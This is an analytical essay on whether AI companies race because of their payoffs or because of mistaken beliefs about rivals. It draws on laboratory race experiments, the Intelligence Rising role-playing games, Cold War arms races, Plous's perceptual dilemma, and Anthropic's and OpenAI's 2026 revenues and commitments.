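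The table leaves out the strategy of being unsafe once and then safe, which finishes half a step ahead of a rival who is always safe. Even when the maximum risk of ruin is 90%, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% risk, so always being safe is not an equilibrium once players can respond to each other. The experimenters built an evolutionary model with four policies, including two that copy the rival after either a safe or an unsafe start. According to a reconstruction in Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues' *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), that model predicts 99% unsafe play at the 10% maximum, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model matches the participants' behavior only with the added assumption that they barely favor policies with higher payoffs.

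### What the participants responded to

The experimenters then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, which is reasonable but gives weaker evidence than a planned test. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 45% chance of an unsafe reply to about 66%.

The size of this effect depends on the analysis. Among participants who had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of playing unsafe next by about 90% in the main regression. In a model that allowed each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, the increase was about 30% and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The regressions explain only a small part of the variation in people's choices.

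The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe, but this was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. It would be fairer to say that some trailing players hurried, and a player's position mattered less consistently than the rival's last move.

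Copying still makes it hard to infer a company's payoffs from its conduct, because it fits both an assurance game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These participants also copied in a game whose single rounds were deadlocks, although the round payments were so small that they had little reason to think about single rounds. Some may have been trying to stay level with their rival, and others may have been unsure what to do and taken the rival's choice as a hint. The regressions pool the three levels of risk, so they do not show whether people copied as much at 10% risk, where always being unsafe was the better policy against either fixed opponent.

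If a company speeds up after its rival does, then, we learn little about whether it would have preferred both to hold back. Even slowing down after a rival slows is weaker evidence for an assurance game than the theory suggests, since people sometimes return restraint when the payoffs give them no reason to. That tendency is mildly encouraging, because if boards behaved at all like these participants, one company's restraint might lead its rival to hold back in a game where a calculating rival would exploit it.

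An important difference from the AI race is that the risk in the experiment fell only on the winner. A participant who stayed safe and lost faced no danger from the rival's recklessness. In models where a catastrophe harms every company, coming second offers no protection, which makes mutual restraint worthwhile for a company that would otherwise be content to let its rival take the risk.

Pham and colleagues, who include both experimenters, had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, human participants made unsafe choices 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%, but did not react to its rival as people did. The team tested only one model thoroughly for comprehension, a small open one. It recalled the rules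 correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time, and its choices shifted when the same game was worded differently. For now, simulated players seem a poor substitute for human ones.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising has a richer world and much less precise payoffs. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Normally, four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team allocates its research effort and takes up to two other actions of its own invention, openly or in secret, before it learns what the others have done. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. At the end, any team that has developed "radically transformative AI", the most advanced level in the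 game, can deploy it, and a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

No team in the 43 games delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew a good deal about AI risk, and teams playing companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

This is mostly weak evidence for the payoff explanation. More than one team often reached the final stage on the last turn, so a team that held back would have seen a rival deploy instead. As in the real race, the players were comparing P with S, and that comparison doesn't distinguish the two games. Because it was the last turn, nobody could return a favor later either.

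The outcomes of agreements are more informative. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. A team that cheats while expecting the others to comply is choosing T over R, which fits a prisoner's dilemma. But a team that expects the others to cheat would also cheat in an assurance game, and the analysis does not record what the cheating teams expected. The facilitators made cheating harder when the teams had put more work into verification, but there are no figures on how much this changed the teams' choices.

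In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying, as *The Manhattan Trap* predicts. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing both sides' political autonomy afterwards. Such an agreement would raise S, the payoff for the state that comes second, and so make restraint less frightening. Games also tended to go better when the teams paused development before the final stage, while there was still time to check the systems and build trust, though the facilitators add that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

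This evidence has serious limits, most of which the facilitators discuss. Three of the facilitators helped design the game, ran all 43 sessions, decided the results of the players' actions, and then wrote up what they had learned. Written records exist for only 17 of the games. The analysis describes patterns with words such as "often" and "usually" and gives no counts, and there was no comparison group playing with different payoffs. The facilitators also describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, with victory conditions for each team, which would tend to make players compete whatever they think about AI.

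### How far players can stand in for boards and governments

The students, the online participants and the role-players each differ from an AI company's board in their own way, so there are different reasons to doubt that each group's results apply to such a board.

The students in van Huyck's experiments understood their payoffs and could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session. A company's board deals with billions of dollars, but it has months to decide, can hire advisers, and may talk to its rivals or let inspectors in. That should make coordination easier than it was for students who could not talk to each other. The higher stakes could make it harder, since players in the three stag hunts settled on racing more reliably when misplaced trust led to larger losses. I expect the comparisons between conditions to carry over better than the percentages. I see no reason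 to think that 72% of AI companies would end up at the worst outcome, but I would be surprised if adding more developers made coordination easier.

Participants in the online race are a worse guide to how a firm weighs risk. An unsafe choice cost them at most a few pounds, and some probably never worked out the odds. A company with analysts would be unlikely to treat a 60% and a 90% chance of ruin as the same. It might also be less inclined to return a rival's restraint out of fairness, because its directors answer to shareholders. But executives are not told the probability of a catastrophe, as the participants were, and may fall back on watching their rivals for the same reason the participants did.

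The role-players come closest to real decision-makers in knowledge. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or AI governance. But they came mostly from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese officials than Western ones. They also had nothing to lose. Their choices are probably better evidence of how informed people expect companies and governments to behave than of how those organisations would behave. These expectations still matter, because executives rely on similar ones to estimate what a rival will do. If people in the field assume that every leader would deploy at the last moment and cheat on an agreement if it could, their trust in each other is likely to be below all but the very lowest of the thresholds calculated so far.

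## Past arms races and what was later learned about the rival

Governments in twentieth-century arms races also had to guess what their rivals would do. Archives, memoirs and defectors have since shown how accurate some of those guesses were, but nobody can yet check the guesses made in the AI race. In the four cases below, historians know roughly what the rival was doing. They know less about what it wanted and still argue about what it would have done if the other side had held back.

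### The German bomb

In August 1939, at the physicist Leo Szilárd's prompting, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved an American programme on 9 October 1941. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP. Many of its scientists, especially those who had fled Europe, joined because they thought they were racing Hitler.

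In June 1942, Germany decided against an atomic bomb effort comparable to the American one. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that relies mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, gives three reasons. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms production needed the same materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere. American physicists had the same worry, but their calculations persuaded them that it would not happen.

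Germany held back because a bomb looked slow and expensive, which doesn't suggest that it preferred mutual restraint. Hitler would presumably have wanted a bomb that could be ready in time. The Manhattan Project scientists overestimated Germany's effort to build a bomb but were probably right that it wanted one. Their fear was also reasonable at the start, since German scientists had discovered fission and Germany gave up on a bomb only eight months after Roosevelt's decision. Historians still dispute Heisenberg's role. Thomas Powers argued that he quietly discouraged the German project, while Paul Lawrence Rose argued that he got the physics wrong.

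The essay argues that without the fear of Germany, the United States would not have "sprinted" to build the bomb, and that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. After the war, such spending would have been harder to justify, and the Soviet Union caught up by 1949 only with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. A decade seems high, because fission was public knowledge, a British committee had reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and from December 1941 the United States was fighting a war in which any decisive weapon would have attracted money. The fear of Germany probably explains the project's early start and urgency better than it explains why the United States eventually had a bomb.

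The United States finished and used the atomic bomb after the fear of a German one had gone, which favours the payoff explanation. In late 1944, an Allied mission following the advance through Europe found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later recalled his relief that the United States would not need to use its own, and an officer's reply that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project out of fear of a German bomb, left that December, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, despite a July petition in which Szilárd and other scientists urged limits on the bomb's use.

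By then the Manhattan Project had nearly reached its goal and the war with Japan was continuing. Historians dispute how much the wish to impress the Soviet Union mattered alongside the wish to end that war. Either motive was a reason to finish the bomb even if Germany had none. But this doesn't show that Roosevelt would have started the project for those reasons, because finishing a weapon is a much easier decision than starting one.

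### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November, a presidential commission produced the Gaither Report, which warned that the United States was falling behind. For the next few years, many American officials believed in a "missile gap". *The Missile Gap Controversy* (Licklider, 1970) traces the dispute to intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union might have more operational ICBMs than the United States in the early 1960s. Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, remembered predictions of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade.

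In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), while Ellsberg put the American force at about forty. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate dated 21 September, reported "a sharp downward revision" in estimated Soviet ICBM strength because of new information. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had claimed to be turning out missiles "like sausages", so the United States was partly responding to a bluff. The Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against building up its first ICBM, a cumbersome rocket that needed large launch sites.

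Some people were honestly mistaken about the missile gap, while others had something to gain from it. American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time (David, 2020), so analysts had reason to distrust low estimates. A CIA history of the dispute blames a large "information gap" that spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed only in late 1961 (CIA, 1975). But the analysts never agreed. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force analysts claimed that there could be hundreds of Soviet ICBMs, while CIA analysts thought there were at most a dozen. The high estimates suited the Air Force, which would operate the American missiles built in response. Exaggerating the gap also suited Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Day disputes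 the common story that John F. Kennedy did not know the real state of affairs until he took office.

If the Air Force believed in the gap partly because the gap justified its budget, then payoffs to people inside the government were shaping the government's belief about its rival, which complicates the belief explanation. Better intelligence would correct such a belief more slowly than it would correct an honest error.

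The autumn of 1961 is a rare test case because the United States was still deciding how many missiles to build when it learned that the Soviet Union was not racing. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether plans based on the old estimates were too large and whether they might provoke a Soviet build-up. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, his objections had limited effect, and a meeting in November set the number of ICBMs at 1,200. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that a lack of accurate information had made the build-up necessary. That explains the original plans better than it explains the number chosen in November, because the information had improved greatly by then.

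Without the error, the United States would still have built ICBMs, since Eisenhower had given them top priority in 1955. *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the scare brought the build-up forward by about five years. Albert Wohlstetter (1974), a RAND strategist who had warned that American bombers were vulnerable, thought critics made too much of the episode. He pointed out that the United States had expected a gap for only about three years and had then underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen since the high level of 1956–1961, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which each side's build-up drives the other's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, likewise disputes the claim that others would stop building if the United States did.

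Wohlstetter's figures concern the later years more than the scare, but they suggest that the Soviet Union wanted a large missile force and was waiting for a better missile. If so, the United States was wrong about the timing and scale of the Soviet buildup, and a mutual promise of restraint in 1958 might have lasted only until the better missile was ready.

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

Evidence from the race to build a hydrogen bomb points towards payoffs as the driver. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, American officials argued over whether to build the new weapon, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. President Truman decided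 to go ahead with it in January 1950. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device four years before the missile gap began.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, believed that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, from developing it, even if Truman had decided against an American one. He wrote in his memoirs that he thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness. Sakharov had joined a group studying the weapon in 1948, well before Truman's decision.

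The two reactions Sakharov describes fit different explanations. A leader who sees the rival's restraint as weakness to exploit prefers racing alone to mutual restraint (T to R), and no assurance would stop him. A leader who sees it as a trick thinks it is almost certainly not real, so he would race even in an assurance game. Sakharov's account makes it likely that American restraint would have failed, but it doesn't show whether payoffs or beliefs would have been the reason. He was also a young physicist inferring what Stalin thought, and he wrote about it decades later.

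The historian David Holloway, who studied the Soviet programme in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also doubted that Stalin would have matched American restraint. But Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited even if the Soviet Union had gone first, because large American fission bombs and the country's ability to catch up would have protected it. In the terms used here, York thought S was not much worse than P.

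Historians dispute how much the Soviets learned from the American hydrogen bomb test of November 1952. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested in 1990 that its fallout contained clues to the design. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, denied this. The first Soviet hydrogen device, tested in August 1953, used a different and more limited design, and the Soviets did not test the more powerful two-stage kind until November 1955. If Hirsch and Mathews were right, the Soviet bomb would have taken longer had the United States not held its test, even though Stalin wanted the bomb.

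### Soviet biological weapons after the ban

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

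This looks like T above R, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after its rival had stopped. *Are you really in a race?* instead interprets the case as a mistaken race, in which Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the treaty, and cheated at least partly in response. Some evidence supports this. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he visited the old American sites in 1991 and found nothing. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued in 2000 that false reports that the FBI fed to Moscow through a double agent may have encouraged that belief.

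We can't infer what the Soviet leadership thought from Alibek's sincerity, because the people running a secret programme have every reason to tell their staff that the enemy is doing the same. Even a sincere belief that the Americans were cheating might not explain the programme. Nixon's advisers had concluded that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones to deter an attack. If the same was true of the Soviet Union, it had little to lose by holding back while the Americans cheated, so P−S was small and even modest trust should have been enough for restraint. A government that still went ahead probably saw some advantage in having the weapons, or had scientists and officers who wanted to keep their work.

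The convention provided for no inspections, so it could not correct a false belief about the rival. The Soviet Union certainly faced a restrained rival, but it had no reliable way of knowing this. That leaves some doubt about what would otherwise be the strongest historical evidence for the payoff explanation.

### Plous's perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous approached the question more directly, by asking politicians how they valued the four outcomes. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) compared how US senators and "surrogate Soviet political elites", who stood in for Soviet leaders, valued arming and disarming. It also reviewed public declarations by both governments. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) added surveys in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what American and Soviet leaders preferred.

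From this evidence he concluded that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma." Each side prefers mutual arms reductions to every other outcome and most wants to avoid disarming while the other arms, but thinks the other would most like to arm alone. The table illustrates this with the payoffs from the first section's assurance game and prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for a player | What each side wants | What each side thinks the other wants |
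|---|---|---|
| Both disarm (R) | 4 | 4 |
| It arms and the other disarms (T) | 3 | 5 |
| Both arm (P) | 2 | 2 |
| It disarms and the other arms (S) | 0 | 0 |

Each side thinks arming is the other's dominant strategy, so it expects a payoff of 2 from arming and 0 from disarming, and it arms. The other side takes this as proof of what it already thought. Both sides have the payoffs of an assurance game, but each acts as though its rival had those of a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the chains of doubt described earlier, this race can happen even if neither side wants to arm alone.

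If Plous was right, one side could break the pattern by disarming a little and letting the other respond. He recommended a clear, time-limited series of these steps, which limits the damage if the rival takes advantage. In an experiment reported in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation among people in a perceptual dilemma than among people in a prisoner's dilemma. Carrying on as before kept both groups competitive.

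An example with invented numbers shows why he wanted a series. Suppose a country thinks there is only a 5% chance that its rival prefers mutual restraint. It also thinks that such a rival would make a real cut in its weapons half the time, while a rival that wanted to arm alone would make one 5% of the time, as a trick. One cut raises the 5% to about 34%, still well below the trust threshold of 2/3. A second cut raises it to about 84%, assuming that a rival that has made one cut as a trick still has only a 5% chance of making another.

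In September 1991, as the Cold War was ending, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. These announcements fit a perceptual dilemma, although the Soviet Union was falling apart and Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring scattered warheads home. Plous wrote in 1993, however, that the two sides' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

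### How far to trust the rankings

The surveys are weak evidence because respondents may not have been candid and the samples may not have been representative. A senator who privately hoped for American superiority would have had good reason to tell a researcher that he preferred mutual disarmament. Public declarations are worse evidence, especially Soviet ones. When Plous reviewed them in 1985, the Soviet Union was publicly committed to the ban on biological weapons while secretly breaking it.

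Respondents were probably more candid about the other side, though hawkish politicians gain from describing the enemy as aggressive. The choice of respondents matters more here, because the claim that both sides misperceived each other requires knowing what both really wanted, and stand-ins for the Soviet leadership can't establish that. Answers from Australian and Israeli legislators can show that the superpowers looked aggressive from outside, but not what Moscow or Washington preferred. The Australian evidence is also mixed. In another survey, of federal parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and members of peace groups, respondents more often described the superpowers' relationship as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma.

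Even so, Plous asked the right people the right question, at least on the American side. Nobody appears to have published a survey in which AI executives or government officials rank the same four outcomes and then guess how their rivals would rank them. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues use, AI researchers estimate how likely a disaster is, which bears on the size of the danger but not on whether they would prefer to win alone.

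Such a survey would be cheap, and anonymity would help respondents answer candidly. Their guesses about their rivals might be more useful than their own preferences. If most executives at several companies ranked mutual restraint first and most thought that their rivals would rather race alone, at least one set of answers would have to be wrong. Publishing the results could do some good even if a few respondents had lied, because the rivals' trust only has to rise above a threshold.

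### From missiles to commercial AI

Intercontinental missiles bring in no revenue, and their value in 1961 depended mostly on what the other side had. The news that the Soviet Union had four of them therefore removed much of the case for a hurried build-up. An AI model brings in revenue whether or not a rival has a better one. A company that learned its rival had stopped would lose one reason to hurry, but it would also gain the rival's customers. Mistaken beliefs about a rival, like those of 1939 and 1957, can therefore explain less of a commercial race, and correcting them would change less.

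Mistakes about whether a rival is racing at all are also less likely with AI than they were with Soviet missiles. American officials had to infer the size of the Soviet missile force from a few tests and photographs, whereas AI companies sell their products and anyone can try them. It is much harder to tell how close a rival is to ASI, or whether a government is running a secret project. Companies also have reason to exaggerate their progress to investors, as Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile progress to Washington.

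*Are you really in a race?* warns that Americans concerned about AI safety could talk themselves into supporting a government AI sprint because they fear a Chinese one. It puts the yearly cost of such a sprint at 0.4% of American GDP, about $84 billion. The warning seems sound for governments, but companies no longer need a government decision to race.

Past arms races are probably a better guide to why the AI race might continue than to why it began. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had passed, and the United States kept its missile plans after learning that the missile gap did not exist. By then, people had built factories, careers and budgets around each race. AI companies with data centres under construction might well carry on too, even if they learned that they had sped up because of a mistake about a rival.

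Biological weapons are a better comparison than missiles for verifying an AI slowdown. Satellites could count missile sites, and they can see large data centres, but the Soviet biological weapons programme was hidden inside an organisation that also did legitimate medical work. Research into better algorithms looks much the same whether a company is racing or holding back. Outsiders might therefore confirm that a company had stopped building data centres long before they could confirm that it had stopped improving its models.

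The American companies know each other far better than the American and Soviet governments knew each other. Their staff move between them, as Jacob Coxon did. Large errors about what a rival wants, like those Plous described, are easier to imagine between the American and Chinese governments than between two firms in San Francisco.

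## What firms gain from being ahead

A company has two commercial reasons to improve its AI models. The first is the gain from having strong AI at all. Businesses will pay for a model that writes good code even if three other companies sell one too, and a company that develops more slowly still earns this money, only later. The second is the gain from having strong AI before rivals do. Only this second gain is a payoff to racing, and it disappears if every company slows down together.

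A company gains from having AI in all four outcomes, so that gain largely cancels out when it compares their payoffs. The gain from being ahead raises T−R, which is what a company gains by racing while its rival holds back, and P−S, which is what it loses by holding back while its rival races. The size of both differences depends on how much a lead earns and how long it lasts.

### How large the prize is

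Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so its figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion. Quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited, though publishing false ones carries legal risk.

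OpenAI has published no equivalent accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives its revenue for the same quarter as $10 billion, citing a person who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The operating loss in the table below comes from another unnamed source, cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The November revenue comes from people familiar with the matter, quoted in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Only the figure for the end of September has a named source. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave it in an interview as close to $50 billion a year.

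| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss in that quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Spending commitments to about 2030 | $452 billion | About $750 billion |
| Latest valuation | $2 trillion (first day of trading) | $1.25 trillion (private funding round) |

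Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it is partly a forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Anthropic records the full value of some sales through cloud companies and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, 2026). This makes Anthropic look somewhat larger relative to OpenAI than it is.

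The market is clearly large enough for firms to compete over. Industry spending on AI infrastructure may reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, according to *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, an editorial in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. But even in an enormous market, firms could gain little from racing if every careful developer got much the same share.

### How much of the growth came from being ahead

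By a rough estimate, market growth accounts for about $6 billion of the increase in Anthropic's quarterly revenue since the third quarter of 2025, and its larger share of the market for about $9 billion. Anthropic took in about $1.4 billion in that quarter. OpenAI's revenue has nearly tripled since then, which implies that it started from about $3.5 billion. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue was therefore about 28%, and a year later it was 63%. Had the share stayed at 28%, Anthropic would have taken in about $7.7 billion in the latest quarter.

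Roughly 60% of Anthropic's growth over that year came from outperforming its closest competitor, OpenAI, mostly thanks to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. This is a large reward for being ahead, although the estimate leaves out Google and every other seller. It also counts spending that would not exist without good coding tools, so Anthropic did not take that money from OpenAI.

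OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year it fell behind, which suggests that a rival's progress does a company little harm, at least while the market is growing this fast. That would weaken the belief explanation, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the range of danger in which firms' expectations decide the outcome narrows as that harm, β, shrinks. In their example β is 1 and the range runs from 0.5 to 1. If β were 0.3 and nothing else changed, the range would run only from 0.85 to 1, and below 0.85 the firms would be in a deadlock. Revenue is an imperfect guide, since the model is about profit and OpenAI's losses are heavy.

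Shorter periods show a weaker effect. Newspapers described the third quarter of 2026 as OpenAI's recovery and Anthropic's slowdown, yet both companies grew by nearly 50% and Anthropic's share stayed at 63%. The gap then widened again. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, while OpenAI's was no higher at the end of November than at the end of September. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal blamed this largely on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

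The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly attributes Anthropic's slower summer to users disliking several of its models and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The slowdown also had other causes. Grandhi (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that in August Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its usage policies and had supplied 5–7% of its revenue since January. Having the best model seems linked to growing fastest, but two companies and a handful of quarters are too little evidence to show how strong the link is.

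### How long a lead lasts

Leads in capability are short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so a company that doesn't improve its own for half a year may find customers using something as good at a fraction of the price. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has remained the best for long. In thezvi's judgment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-6 Astra as the best model during September 2026.

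Prices for a given level of ability fall just as fast. Morningstar, an investment research company cited by TechCentral.ie, found that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by a factor of five in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

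*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives some evidence on how quickly customers follow the best or cheapest model. It studied daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. New models gained most of their users within weeks, some by taking them from older models and others mainly by adding new use. Many applications used several models at once. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers are probably the least loyal in the market, and they were spending only about $200,000 a day in April 2025.

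Vercel, another platform that passes requests to different models, has more recent data. Open models processed more than half of its text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money. Customers apparently moved routine work to cheap models and kept paying for the best one where quality mattered. If so, being second-best at the top of the market would cost a firm much more than one would expect from the four-month gap in ability.

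According to *Anthropic* (2026), by the investor-data firm PitchBook, leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to 12 months, but switching costs last because companies build Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. Anthropic's filing gives this some support. More than half of the customers that bring in at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

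Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, and five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one business founder called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". A temporary lead can win customers who stay after it ends, but there is no evidence yet of how these customers behave when their supplier is behind for a long period.

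### Why a short lead makes a pause harder

Short leads calm the race between two companies that are level, since a lead that lasts four months is worth less than one that lasts a year. But a short lead also makes it more dangerous for a company already in front to stop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies share a market worth 10 a month. Each earns 5 when their models are equally good. When one is ahead, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. If the companies start level and only one sprints, it earns an extra 3 a month until the other catches up. That comes to 12 if catching up takes four months and 36 if it takes a year. The company that holds back loses the same amount, so T−R (the gain from sprinting when the other holds back) and P−S (the loss avoided by sprinting when the other sprints) are both 12 in the first case and 36 in the second, before counting any danger.

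Suppose one company is ahead and stops for six months while its rival carries on. If its lead is a year, it is still ahead at the end and has lost nothing. If its lead is four months, it falls behind for the last two, and its monthly income drops from 8 to 2. It loses 12 by the end of the pause, and 24 more if it takes another four months to regain the lead.

The effect on trust follows from the threshold formula. If racing by anyone brings a shared danger that each company values at 40, then:

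| Situation | T−R before the danger | P−S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level companies, lead lasts a year | 36 | 36 | 90% |
| Level companies, lead lasts four months | 12 | 12 | 30% |
| Company with a one-year lead | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Company with a four-month lead | 0 | 12 to 36 | 23% to 47% |

T−R is 0 in the last two rows because a company already in front earns 8 a month whether or not it extends its lead over a rival that has stopped. Its only reason to keep going is that the rival may not have stopped. Shared beliefs are therefore a plausible explanation for why a company with a short lead keeps racing, if it takes the danger seriously. A company that is behind or level still gains by racing against a rival that holds back.

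Open models weaken this a little, because their developers may not be part of any agreement. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to a pause, all three might be selling models no better than free ones four months later. Each would lose money even though the others had kept their word, which lowers R.

It is hard to measure how much a firm loses from a gap between releases. Models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, but this doesn't show that a six-month pause would cost the company most of its income. Customers usually move to the new version when it appears, and many would have stayed with the old one if Anthropic had released nothing, so the share depends more on how often the company replaces its products. Anthropic's own experience suggests a smaller loss. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei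 later wrote that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. Revenue still more than doubled in each of the first two quarters, though it might have grown faster without the delay.

### Bills that continue during a pause

A company that pauses alone loses revenue while still paying most of its costs. Anthropic charges customers mostly by usage, but many of its computing costs are fixed, and it warns investors that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

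Anthropic's commitments total about $901 billion, of which about $452 billion is due before the end of 2030. At October's rate of sales, it would take in about $344 billion over that period, so its revenue would have to keep growing to cover these bills, even without counting staff pay. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts early. It can end a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, for example, but its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036.

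A six-month pause still looks affordable. About $71 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and then raised $81 billion by selling shares. OpenAI is in a weaker position, with larger losses and more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If its operating loss stayed at $10.9 billion a quarter, that money would last about three years, but its signed commitments imply that its costs will rise. Neither company would go bankrupt by pausing for six months, but both would be paying for a great deal of computing power that earned less than they had planned.

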